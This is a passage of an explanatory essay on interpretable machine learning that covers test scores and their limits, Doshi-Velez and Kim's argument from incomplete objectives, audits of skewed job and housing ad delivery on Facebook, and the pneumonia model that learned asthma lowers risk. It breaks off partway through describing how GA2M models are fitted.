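# Cases that motivate interpretable models: science, safety, ethics and mismatched objectives

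## What it means to train a model and to explain it

Machine learning is a way of getting a computer to make predictions using a rule learned from past examples rather than one written by a programmer. The learned rule is called a model. Hospitals use models to estimate which patients are likely to die, lenders use them to estimate who will fail to repay, and scientists use them to look for patterns in datasets too large for anyone to read through. A person can see how the inputs lead to the output in some models, but not in many others. The research field that tries to make models' predictions understandable to people is called interpretable machine learning or explainable AI. It has old roots in statistics, but Molnar (2025), in the introduction to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, dates its rapid growth to around 2015.

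The usual argument for interpretability starts from the fact that developers train a model to do well on one quantity that a computer can calculate, while the people who use the model also care about other things, such as safety or fairness. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) mentions a model of pneumonia deaths that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. The model was accurate about its data but would have been dangerous as a guide to who needs care. Whether explanations are the right answer to cases like this depends a good deal on what training and testing already do.

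### Training and testing

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 old loans. Each loan is a case. For each case, the lender knows two *features*, the borrower's income and the number of payments the borrower missed in the year before the loan. The lender also knows the outcome, which is whether the borrower defaulted. For a new applicant, the lender has only the features and wants a probability of default.

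The course notes in Boston University's *Generalization* give the general recipe. The developer fixes a set of possible rules, picks an error function that measures how far a rule's predictions miss, and has a computer search the set for the rule with the smallest error. The lender's set might contain every rule of this form:

log odds of default = a + b × (missed payments) + c × (income in thousands)

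The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The computer adjusts a, b and c to make the average penalty over the old loans as low as possible. A loan's penalty is large if the rule confidently predicted the wrong outcome. If the search ends at a = −3, b = 0.7 and c = −0.02, an applicant who earns 40 thousand and has missed two payments gets log odds of −3 + (0.7 × 2) − (0.02 × 40) = −2.4, or a probability of default of about 8%.

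The *objective* is the quantity that the search minimises (or, in other set-ups, maximises). The search chooses the values of a, b and c using only the objective. The lender may also want a rule that still works in a recession, or one that applicants would accept as reasonable, but the objective doesn't include either of these aims.

A small error on the training cases is weak evidence that a rule will do well on new ones. The Boston University notes show this with ten points taken from a sine curve, with random noise added. A polynomial of degree nine passes through all ten points, so its training error is zero, but it does badly on new points from the same curve. A cubic misses some of the ten but does best on the new points. The degree-nine polynomial has fitted the noise, which is called *overfitting*. The standard protection is to keep some cases out of training as a *test set* and score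 the finished model on them. Our lender might train on 700 loans and hold back 300.

A test set gives a fair estimate of a model's error only if nobody uses it to choose between models. In a Boston University simulation, an analyst scored up to fifty variants of a model on the same six test points and reported the best score. The true error stopped falling after about five variants, but the reported error kept falling, and by twenty variants it was lower than any model could achieve given the noise. Careful developers therefore use a separate *validation set* to pick the model and look at the test set only once.

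### What a good test score establishes

A common test score for yes-or-no outcomes is the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of real positives a model catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. Google's *Classification*, a lesson for beginners, gives an equivalent but more intuitive definition of the AUC as the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, of five borrowers in the test set, two defaulted, with predicted risks of 40% and 15%, and three repaid, with predicted risks of 20%, 10% and 5%. The defaulter has the higher predicted risk in five of the six possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

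The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. They tested it on 894 women from a later study than the one used to develop it. Of these women, 434 had a malignant tumour, and the AUC was 0.91. They then consider dividing every predicted probability by 100, which would preserve the order and therefore the AUC. But no woman would have a predicted risk above 1%, so surgeons who reserve advanced surgery for risks of 10% or more, a threshold specialists often recommend, would not offer it to anyone.

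The AUC also doesn't account for the harm that mistakes cause. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour, and whether that is acceptable is a medical question. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful. They recommend reporting it with a check on whether the probabilities match observed frequencies (*calibration*) and a measure of whether the model leads to better decisions.

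A more general account of what test scores can support comes from Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. The score is an average over the test cases. What people want to know is the *expected error*, the average over an endless supply of new cases from the same source. The score is a sound estimate of the expected error under three conditions:

- the test cases are independent of the model, so that for instance nobody trained on them;
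- they are independent draws from a single distribution;
- there are enough of them.

If these hold, the lender has learned that the model will do about as well on new applicants who resemble the old ones. The lender needs extra premises to conclude that the model will work at another bank or that using it will lead to better lending. Freiesleben and Zezulka insist that each of these premises needs its own evidence. Medical researchers can get some of this evidence by *external validation*, which means testing a model on people from a different place, period or setting.

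A further problem, and a stronger reason to want explanations, is that a model can get a valid test score with a rule that nobody would accept. Molnar's examples include a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background and a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files. These flaws did not lower the test scores, which is unsurprising, since a test set drawn from the same source as the training set will usually contain the same misleading patterns. Someone who could see what the classifier was using might have noticed the flaw.

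### Interpretable models, black boxes and post-hoc explanations

The loan formula above is an *interpretable model*. Anyone who knows what log odds are can see from it that each missed payment adds 0.7 to them, which roughly doubles the odds of default. The formula is a logistic regression, which Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a later chapter of the same book, treats as a standard example of interpretability by design.

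A neural network is the usual example of a *black-box model*. It passes the inputs through many layers of multiplication by learned weights, with non-linear steps in between, and a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. The lender could own such a network, print out every weight, and still not know why it scored one applicant as a bad risk.

The lender can run a second method on the finished network to get a *post-hoc explanation*. In rough outline, one well-known method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, with a bit more income here and one missed payment fewer there, and records the network's output for each. Then it fits a small linear formula to those outputs. This formula is the explanation, and it describes how the network behaves for people similar to this applicant, but not what happens inside the network.

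A post-hoc explanation is a model of a model, and it can be wrong about the model it describes. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *predictive accuracy*, which is how well the model fits the data, from *descriptive accuracy*, which is how well an explanation captures what the model has learned. Descriptive accuracy is a real worry for the network but hardly an issue for the loan formula, where the explanation is the model itself. Lipton adds that developers who tune explanations until people find them satisfying may end up with ones that are plausible but misleading. Post-hoc explanation is attractive because the developer can keep whatever model predicts best, but researchers disagree about whether that is worth it when the stakes are high.

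The distinction between the two kinds of model is less clear than the examples suggest. Lipton points out that a linear formula with thousands of features, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a small neural network. A readable formula shows correctly how the model calculates, but it can still mislead someone who takes it as a description of the world. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

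### Explaining a whole model and explaining one decision

We can ask why a model behaves as it does in general or why it produced one particular output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call these global and local interpretability. They give the examples of asking which features govern the formation of galaxies (global) and why a lender rejected a particular application (local).

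The global explanation of the loan formula is that each missed payment doubles the odds of default and each extra 10 thousand of income cuts them by about 18%. The local explanation for our applicant follows from this by arithmetic. The two missed payments added 1.4 to the log odds, and without them the predicted risk would have been about 2% instead of 8%.

For a neural network, people use different tools to explain the model as a whole (a global explanation) and to explain a single prediction (a local explanation). A common global method shuffles the values of one feature across all the cases and measures how much the model's error grows. A common local method, the *counterfactual explanation*, looks for changes to an applicant's features that would have produced a different prediction. Generalising from local explanations is risky. Lipton gives the example of saliency maps, which mark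 the parts of an image that most influence a network's output and may look very different after a single pixel changes. A map that highlights the snow in one wolf picture is a good reason to suspect the classifier, but someone would have to look at many more pictures to find out how much it relies on snow overall.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, as a hypothesis to test, that global explanations suit science and the search for bias, while local ones suit a person who needs a justification for a specific decision.

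### A word without an agreed definition

The idea of a model that a person "can understand" is loose, and the field has not made it precise. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a person can follow. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that this definition and its main rivals provide no way to test whether a model meets them. They propose four formal conditions, the most intuitive of which is that a user can correctly predict the model's outputs. This is hard to check directly even for black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, because a complete check would have to cover all 2^100 (about 10^30) possible images. They also argue that this condition is not enough, since a person might predict the outputs without understanding how the model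 produces them.

Other work from 2026 defines interpretability in different ways. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) counts releasing code and documenting training as part of interpretability. *GFGE* (2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can reach a meaningful understanding, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) define an interpretable model as one that minimises error subject to the constraint of being interpretable for a particular user, but they say that what would formally satisfy the constraint "remains an open question". A decade earlier, Lipton asked that anyone who calls a model interpretable say in which sense, and that still seems like the best available policy.

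### Where the list of motivating cases came from

Since nobody agreed on what interpretability was, Lipton asked what people wanted it for and found five answers in the literature: trust, clues about causes, models that carry over to new settings, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair decisions. Some of these reasons seemed weak. If trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, then enough accuracy should produce it and an explanation adds nothing. But Lipton saw something common to the demands for explanation. The usual test scores are calculated from only the predictions and the true outcomes, so people who also want an explanation presumably want something the scores do not capture. For example, a company that uses a model to hire people wants productive staff, but it also wants its decisions to be ethical and legal, which it typically cannot optimise directly.

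Doshi-Velez and Kim turned this kind of observation into a list of scenarios, which they trace to an *incompleteness* in the way people have stated the problem:

- Scientific understanding, where a person wants knowledge and has no complete way to state what would count as knowledge.
- Safety, where nobody can list all the situations in which a complex system might fail.
- Ethics, where a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to write fully into the system.
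- Mismatched objectives, where the algorithm optimises a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- Trade-offs between objectives, where two well-defined aims compete, such as privacy and the quality of predictions.

They do not think every system needs an explanation. Software that sorts letters by postal code does not need one, either because its mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that it works.

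Trade-offs between two aims fit the list less well than the other four scenarios. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow that both aims may be fully specified, in which case people don't know how much of one they must give up to get more of the other. They present all five scenarios as illustrations and do not test whether an explanation exposes the problem in any of them. They call for such experiments, ideally with the doctors or other experts who would do the real task.

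## The argument from an incomplete objective

In all five of Doshi-Velez and Kim's scenarios, the formal statement of the problem omits something that people want from the model (a *desideratum*). This hinders testing as well as training, because a test cannot measure a quantity that nobody has specified.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of uncertainty is the estimated position of a missile. Suppose one radar puts the missile 10.0 km away with a standard error of 0.3 km, and another puts it 10.6 km away with a standard error of 0.6 km. If the errors are independent, the standard method weights each reading by one over its squared standard error, giving weights of 80% and 20%. The combined estimate is 10.12 km, with a standard error of about 0.27 km. The exact position remains unknown, but the people tracking the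 missile know roughly how wrong they are likely to be, and they can calculate how much a third radar would help.

A small dataset or a poor sensor produces variance that an analyst can quantify, while an incomplete objective produces "some kind of unquantified bias". The lender with 1,000 old loans has both problems. Its estimate that each missed payment adds 0.7 to the log odds of default is rough, but the lender can calculate the standard error, which would be about a tenth as large with 100,000 loans. More loans would not make the formula reflect whether applicants would accept it as reasonable.

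Lipton adds that the world may change once people start using a model. Borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming better able to repay. A model that forecasts crime accurately may not account for the effect of its own forecasts, which lead to more policing in neighbourhoods that were already overpoliced. An objective that measures error on past cases includes neither effect.

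A problem can also become more fully specified over time. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that fairness and privacy researchers have formalised some criteria in their fields and made a lot of progress without needing interpretability. They still list ethics as a scenario that calls for interpretability, because a developer who protects specific groups may miss a bias nobody had considered.

The table gives an example of an objective for each scenario and what it leaves out.

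| Scenario | What the objective might measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Error in predicting an outcome | Whether a pattern counts as knowledge |
| Safety | Performance in the situations tested | Failures in situations nobody listed |
| Ethics | Error in predicting who repays a loan | Fairness, including biases nobody thought of |
| Mismatched objectives | Control of cholesterol | Whether patients stick to the treatment |
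| Multi-objective trade-offs | Privacy and prediction quality, each separately | How much of one to give up for the other |

A *multi-objective trade-off* arises when two well-defined goals compete, so that improving one tends to worsen the other. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples include privacy versus prediction quality and privacy versus non-discrimination. For instance, a lender that doesn't record applicants' race protects their privacy but makes it harder to check whether it treats racial groups alike. People may have to decide case by case how to balance the two goals.

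### The argument in five premises

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether that reasoning is sound according to the criteria they could not quantify. Stated in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. The objective omits something that matters when people use the model.
2. Nobody can write the omitted thing into the objective, or test for it, beforehand.
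3. An explanation shows truly what the model relies on.
4. A person who sees the explanation recognises the fault.
5. Someone can then mend the fault or withhold the model.

The conclusion is that people should have an explanation of the model before they rely on it. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons why training and testing are not enough, and premises 3 to 5 are reasons why an explanation would help. For an explanation to help in the pneumonia case, a doctor would have to see that the model treats asthma as protective, realise why that is dangerous, and have the power to act on it.

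The argument depends on all five premises. If premise 2 is false, developers can add the missing desideratum to the objective or test for it, and may not need an explanation. If premise 3 is false, the doctor is inspecting an explanation of some other model. Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude only that explanations are one way to make the effects of a gap visible. That conclusion doesn't require premise 5, but seeing a fault doesn't help a patient much if nobody can fix or avoid it.

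The scenarios differ in which premises they rely on most. The safety scenario depends most on premise 2, because the reason for explaining a self-driving car is that nobody can list every situation it will meet. It also needs a strong version of premise 3, since the explanation has to hold in untested situations.

The ethics case depends on premises 2 and 4. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the example of word embeddings, numerical representations of words that a computer learns from text. Nobody meant to build gender-biased embeddings, and people noticed the bias only afterwards. An explanation would have prevented this only if a reader could recognise a kind of unfairness they hadn't been looking for.

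In science, the word "fault" fits only loosely, because the scientist is hoping for a discovery. The argument here depends mainly on premises 3 and 4. The explanation must correctly describe what the model learned, and the scientist must be able to tell a real finding from an accident of the data without a formal standard.

For mismatched objectives, premise 1 is true almost by definition. Premise 5 is harder to defend, because a doctor who learns that a system picks treatments only for their effect on cholesterol still needs data on which patients stop taking their treatment. Premise 2 is also doubtful here, because a hospital with that data could add adherence to the objective.

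The argument hardly applies to multi-objective trade-offs. A developer can't learn from an explanation of one model how much less private a more accurate model would be. The obvious way to find out is to build several models and measure the accuracy and privacy of each. Premise 2 holds only in the sense that nobody may be able to write down the right balance in advance.

### Two exemptions

Doshi-Velez and Kim excuse postal code sorting from explanation on two grounds: its errors are harmless, and it has been thoroughly validated in real use. They intend these grounds to apply to any system. A validated system need not be perfect, as long as people have good reason to trust its decisions.

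The exemption for harmless errors covers cases where premise 1 is false, because whatever the objective omits doesn't matter. Premise 2 is false for well-validated systems, which are exempt because years of use have served as the test.

Besides postal code sorting, their examples are ad servers and aircraft collision avoidance. They don't say which exemption covers which example, but ad servers presumably fall under harmless errors, since a badly chosen ad usually wastes only a little money and attention. They also note that all three systems compute their output without human intervention, but this can't be what exempts the systems, because the same is true of software that refuses loans automatically.

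### Ad servers and the delivery of housing and job ads

An ad server decides which ad each user sees. On Facebook, the advertiser writes the ad, chooses who is eligible to see it and sets a budget. Each time an eligible user could see an ad, the platform holds an auction that takes into account each ad's bid and its predicted relevance to that user.

Some evidence of trouble predates Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 paper. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes a 2013 study in which Sweeney found that Google searches for names given mainly to Black babies were more likely to bring up ads suggesting an arrest record. Sweeney's method could not separate the effect of Google's algorithm from other causes, such as competition between advertisers.

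For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues ran job ads on Facebook at the same time, with the same budget and eligible audience, so all the ads faced the same competition. Only the content and the link differed. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. Housing ads showed little skew by gender, but the Black share of their audiences ranged from 51% to over 72%. Ali and colleagues caution that these figures apply only to their own ads.

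To find the cause, the researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square while the file still contained the picture. When all US users were eligible to see the ads, those with "male" pictures went to an audience of about 60% men and those with "female" pictures to one of about 45% men. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images and predicted who would be interested. The experiment partly explained how the system delivered ads by identifying something it relied on.

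An explanation of the relevance model would still have missed some of the skew. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience ranged from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. They attribute this to competition among advertisers, which makes some users more expensive to reach. Because part of the skew came from the auction, premise 3 has to cover the whole system as people use it, not just the learned part.

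In 2021, Imana and colleagues found a gender skew in job ads on Facebook that qualifications could not explain. US law allows employers to prefer qualified people when they advertise, so Facebook might otherwise have defended the skew as a result of finding qualified people. The researchers compared ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose staff differ by gender. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are mostly women. They found no skew on LinkedIn.

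### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and announced a settlement the same day. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics to decide which eligible users would receive a housing ad. This was its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) contains no finding of liability, so the evidence of the skew comes from the audits, not the case.

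The settlement is interesting for premise 2 because it tried to write the missing desideratum into the system. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how. The basic unit is the *impression*, one display of an ad to one user. For each group, Meta compares the group's share of the ad's impressions with an expected share, which is the group's share of all the ad impressions that eligible users received in the previous 30 days. The settlement's measure of "variance", which is not the usual statistical one, is half the sum of the differences:

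variance = ½ × Σ |expected share − actual share|

If the expected shares are 50% men and 50% women and the actual shares are 40% and 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. When an ad's variance is too high, Meta's Variance Reduction System raises or lowers the bids for particular users to shift the mix. Meta had to keep the variance below 10% by estimated race for 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and by sex for 91.7% of them.

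Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of ads, running one copy with the system on and one with it off. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. This evidence is weakened by how the researchers got the expected shares, which outsiders can't see. They estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that had the system on, so those ads would show low variance if their delivery was close to that average, even if the average was wrong.

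Across all the pairs, ads with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. Imana and colleagues found that the two objectives, even delivery and reach, did not have to be traded off in this way. An alternative that splits the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost.

The new measure was also incomplete. It counts impressions instead of people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero if the expected shares are equal. It also counts all ads equally, so Meta could in principle meet the race target while leaving out the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. They don't show that Meta did this, but they found signs of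 *levelling down*, where the gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains. In four of six comparisons for a hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw the ad when the system was on.

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta said it planned to extend the system to US job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't cover. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its variance by race stayed above 10%, much as it would with the system off.

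In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm for job ads reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). That October, France's rights watchdog also found indirect sex discrimination, a ruling that Meta rejected (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the group behind the Dutch complaint, said in an October 2026 interview that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*).

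### Judging in advance that an objective is complete

Doshi-Velez and Kim may have had ordinary consumer ads in mind, and the exemption is still plausible for those. Ali and colleagues also advertised lists of the year's best albums. Facebook showed the country music list to an audience that was 80% white and the hip-hop list to one that was 13% white. They accept that this might be relevance prediction working as intended. Skewing the audience for a job ad in the same way may be illegal. So whether an ad server's mistakes are harmless depends on what people use it to advertise, and nobody can tell by looking at the software or its objective.

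Long use doesn't make the example work either. Large platforms show ads to billions of people every day and track how they respond. This extensively tests how well the platforms predict responses, but it provides no evidence about who hears of a vacant flat unless someone counts that too.

Exempting a system because its errors are harmless is somewhat circular. To judge that an objective omits nothing important, a person must have thought of everything important, and the argument from incompleteness starts from the fact that people often haven't. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would exempt no system, not even a postal code sorter, which seems too strong. It is more reasonable to treat an exemption as a provisional judgement about one use of a system, to list the harms considered, and to let new evidence overturn it.

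The ad case is strong evidence for premise 1 and for the claim that people overlook things, but much weaker evidence for premise 2, which says that people could not have tested for what they overlooked. Outside researchers discovered the skew without any access to Facebook's model, by picking groups to compare, buying ads and counting who saw them. The work was laborious, partly because Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's audience and the researchers had to infer it from location, but it was possible as soon as someone thought of it.

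Aircraft collision avoidance is a better candidate for exemption. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention it as a system that its users trust, though they cite no validation study. People want the same two things from it whatever the aircraft is carrying. The main one is that two aircraft never come too close, which engineers can specify as a distance and check in simulated encounters. The other is few false alarms, which may compete with the first aim but which engineers can also count.

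Failures are also easier to notice in aviation than in online advertising. Pilots and controllers are likely to know about a near miss, so a long record of safe flights is evidence that the system works. A woman who never saw an ad for a job in the lumber industry cannot know that Facebook was showing it to men, so an ad server can do this for years without anyone complaining.

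## The pneumonia risk model and the asthma pattern

In the pneumonia case that Lipton mentions, researchers found a dangerous pattern by reading what a model had learned, whereas Ali and colleagues found the skew in Facebook's ads from outside. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account, written about twenty years after the event. The project's earlier papers confirm much of the background, but they don't mention the asthma rule, and they suggest that the team gave up less accuracy than the 2015 paper implies.

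### Finding patients who could stay at home

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal model as one that a doctor could work out on paper from a few facts about the patient. The model also had to be very reliable when it recommended home care. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among the patients it labelled low-risk.

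The data came from 78 hospitals in 23 US states and covered patients discharged between July 1987 and December 1988. The team selected 14,199 adults who had caught pneumonia outside hospital, excluding those who had HIV or had been in hospital during the previous week. Clinicians chose 46 variables that might predict death, including age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The team trained its models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died. Because all the patients were in hospital, the team had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying there would also have a very low risk at home.

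One of the methods was a rule learner, a program that searches the training data for if-then rules. For example, it learned that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is low-risk. A second program then chose which rules to keep. If the rules disagreed about a patient, the program took a weighted vote, and if no rule applied, it labelled the patient high-risk.

Ambrosino and colleagues show that accuracy was a poor objective for this task. When they gave equal weight to labelling a patient who died as low-risk and labelling a survivor as high-risk, the chosen rules classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but labelled almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. The researchers then gave the first kind of error 30 times the weight of the second. Accuracy fell to 44.6%, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients labelled low-risk died, which met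 the clinicians' target. The researchers had noticed that their objective omitted something important and added it, but the asthma problem was harder because nobody had thought of it.

### The asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues report that the rule learner produced this rule from one of the project's datasets:

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

Lipton mentions this pattern. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but according to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average for pneumonia patients. A model that had learned the pattern might advise doctors to send asthmatic patients home without that treatment.

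The team had also trained a neural network, its most accurate model and a strong candidate for a clinical trial. Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the network had "certainly" learned it too. They could have dealt with asthma by removing that feature or retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team therefore decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could correct it by changing one weight from negative to positive or to zero.

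None of the published accounts describes a check on whether the network had learned that asthma lowers risk. The team could have done a simple one by changing the asthma entry from "yes" to "no" in asthmatic patients' records and seeing whether the predicted risk went up. A black-box model can be tested this way for a pattern that someone already suspects. But the test would not have helped the team find patterns they didn't suspect, so their main reason for rejecting the network still holds.

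The asthma rule does not appear in the papers from the time. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma among the variables but print only two example rules, neither of which mentions it. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the rule learner generated 738 rules, but it doesn't print an asthma rule or discuss the pattern. The paper calls the black-box nature of neural networks a weakness, because it is hard to inspect what a network has learned or to add medical knowledge to it. The network in the study had only eight hidden units and about 600 weights.

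A later paper from the project, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), used a second dataset. Its final rules drew on 22 variables, which did not include asthma, although the database recorded it. The asthma rule therefore probably came from the data on the 14,199 patients, where the 2015 model found the same pattern.

Because these papers don't mention the rule, the story of how the team found it and what they decided to do rests on later recollection. The omission isn't suspicious, since the papers were about how well the methods predicted and had no room for hundreds of rules. Caruana worked on the project and co-authored both papers by Cooper and colleagues.

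Caruana's later accounts are more cautious about the cause than the 2015 paper, which mentions only the intensive care and presents it as fact. In the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the rule turned up one night and that the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors said that it was "probably" a true pattern in the data and that most of the asthmatic patients had probably been admitted immediately. They also suggested that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

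Neither version reports how many patients with and without asthma went to intensive care, and none of the 46 variables records whether a patient did. *Interpretability, Then What?*, a 2022 paper on tools for editing models, says only that better care "could be" the reason. The doctors knew how hospitals treated such patients, and their explanation is plausible, but the project's papers don't test it.

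### How much accuracy the team gave up

The case is often told as giving up accuracy for safety, so it matters how much better the network was. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues compared eight models on a measure suited to the decision about home care. Each model picked the patients it rated most likely to survive, up to a fixed share of the test set, and the researchers counted how many of those patients had died. For shares between 10% and 60%, the eight models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other. At a share of about 30%, every model's rate was below 1.5%.

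A difference of one percentage point matters when the rates are this low. In a further experiment with many random splits of the data, Cooper and colleagues found that a neural network's error rate at the 30% level averaged 0.9%, or 9 deaths per 1,000 patients picked out. The average was 1.5%, or 15 deaths per 1,000, for a method that compares each patient with similar past patients. The network had no such advantage over logistic regression, one of the three methods with the lowest error rates. The researchers calculated that they would need at least 27,000 test patients, and in some comparisons more than two million, to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and another model.

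Caruana and colleagues gave a different impression in 2015, when they wrote that the network beat logistic regression by a wide margin on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. These figures match the second dataset, where the network's AUC was 0.863 and logistic regression's was 0.774. That dataset had 2,287 patients from five medical institutions and included people treated at home. The models there predicted a "dire outcome", which could be death, a severe complication or certain kinds of admission to intensive care.

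Logistic regression's low score may have had more to do with how Cooper and colleagues built the model than with the method itself. The model's AUC was 0.828 when they trained it on 1,200 patients and fell to 0.774 when they used all 1,601. They suggest that the way they selected variables might be responsible. A set of 35 readable rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network's score.

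Caruana and colleagues reported that the network outperformed logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. So the team gave up some accuracy by choosing a readable model, but probably not much on the data that showed the asthma pattern.

The 2005 paper is also surprisingly positive about the network, given that the project had judged such models too dangerous. The researchers estimated that the network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, compared with the 280 whom doctors actually treated at home, with five dire outcomes in each group. They estimated that this could save about $1.5 billion a year across the United States. They stressed that the estimate was preliminary and that any model would need testing in practice, but they didn't mention the danger of hidden patterns. The estimate also assumes that the 132 hospital patients among the 394 would have done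 just as well at home, and the asthma rule is a reason to doubt such assumptions.

A readable model from this line of work did become a published tool for doctors. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) describes a rule that sorts patients into five classes by risk of death. The researchers derived it from the same 14,199 patients and validated it on 38,039 other inpatients and on the 2,287 patients in the second dataset. Cooper and colleagues noted in 2005 that the rule is based on a logistic regression.

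### A model made of curves

By 2015, Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was as readable as logistic regression and as accurate as a black box. They started from the *generalised additive model*, or GAM, which statisticians had developed in the 1980s. Its general form is:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome, with 1 for death and 0 for survival, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death. The link function g converts this probability into log odds. The baseline β₀ is the same for every patient, and each curve fⱼ gives the points to add for a given value of feature xⱼ. These points are called *risk scores*.

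Logistic regression is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. In the loan formula, each missed payment adds 0.7 no matter how many the borrower has already missed. A GAM can learn that risk stays flat up to a certain age and then climbs. The reader has to look at a graph instead of a single weight, but can still see what each feature contributes.

A GAM cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. Cancer, for instance, might add more risk for a young patient than for an old one. The 2015 model, called a GA2M, therefore has extra terms for selected pairs of features:

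g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A heat map can show each pair term, with one feature along each axis and colour showing the risk score. In the pneumonia model, the combined age and cancer term is highest for the youngest patients with cancer. Caruana and colleagues think this reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

The computer fits the model in four stages, which Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, sets out:

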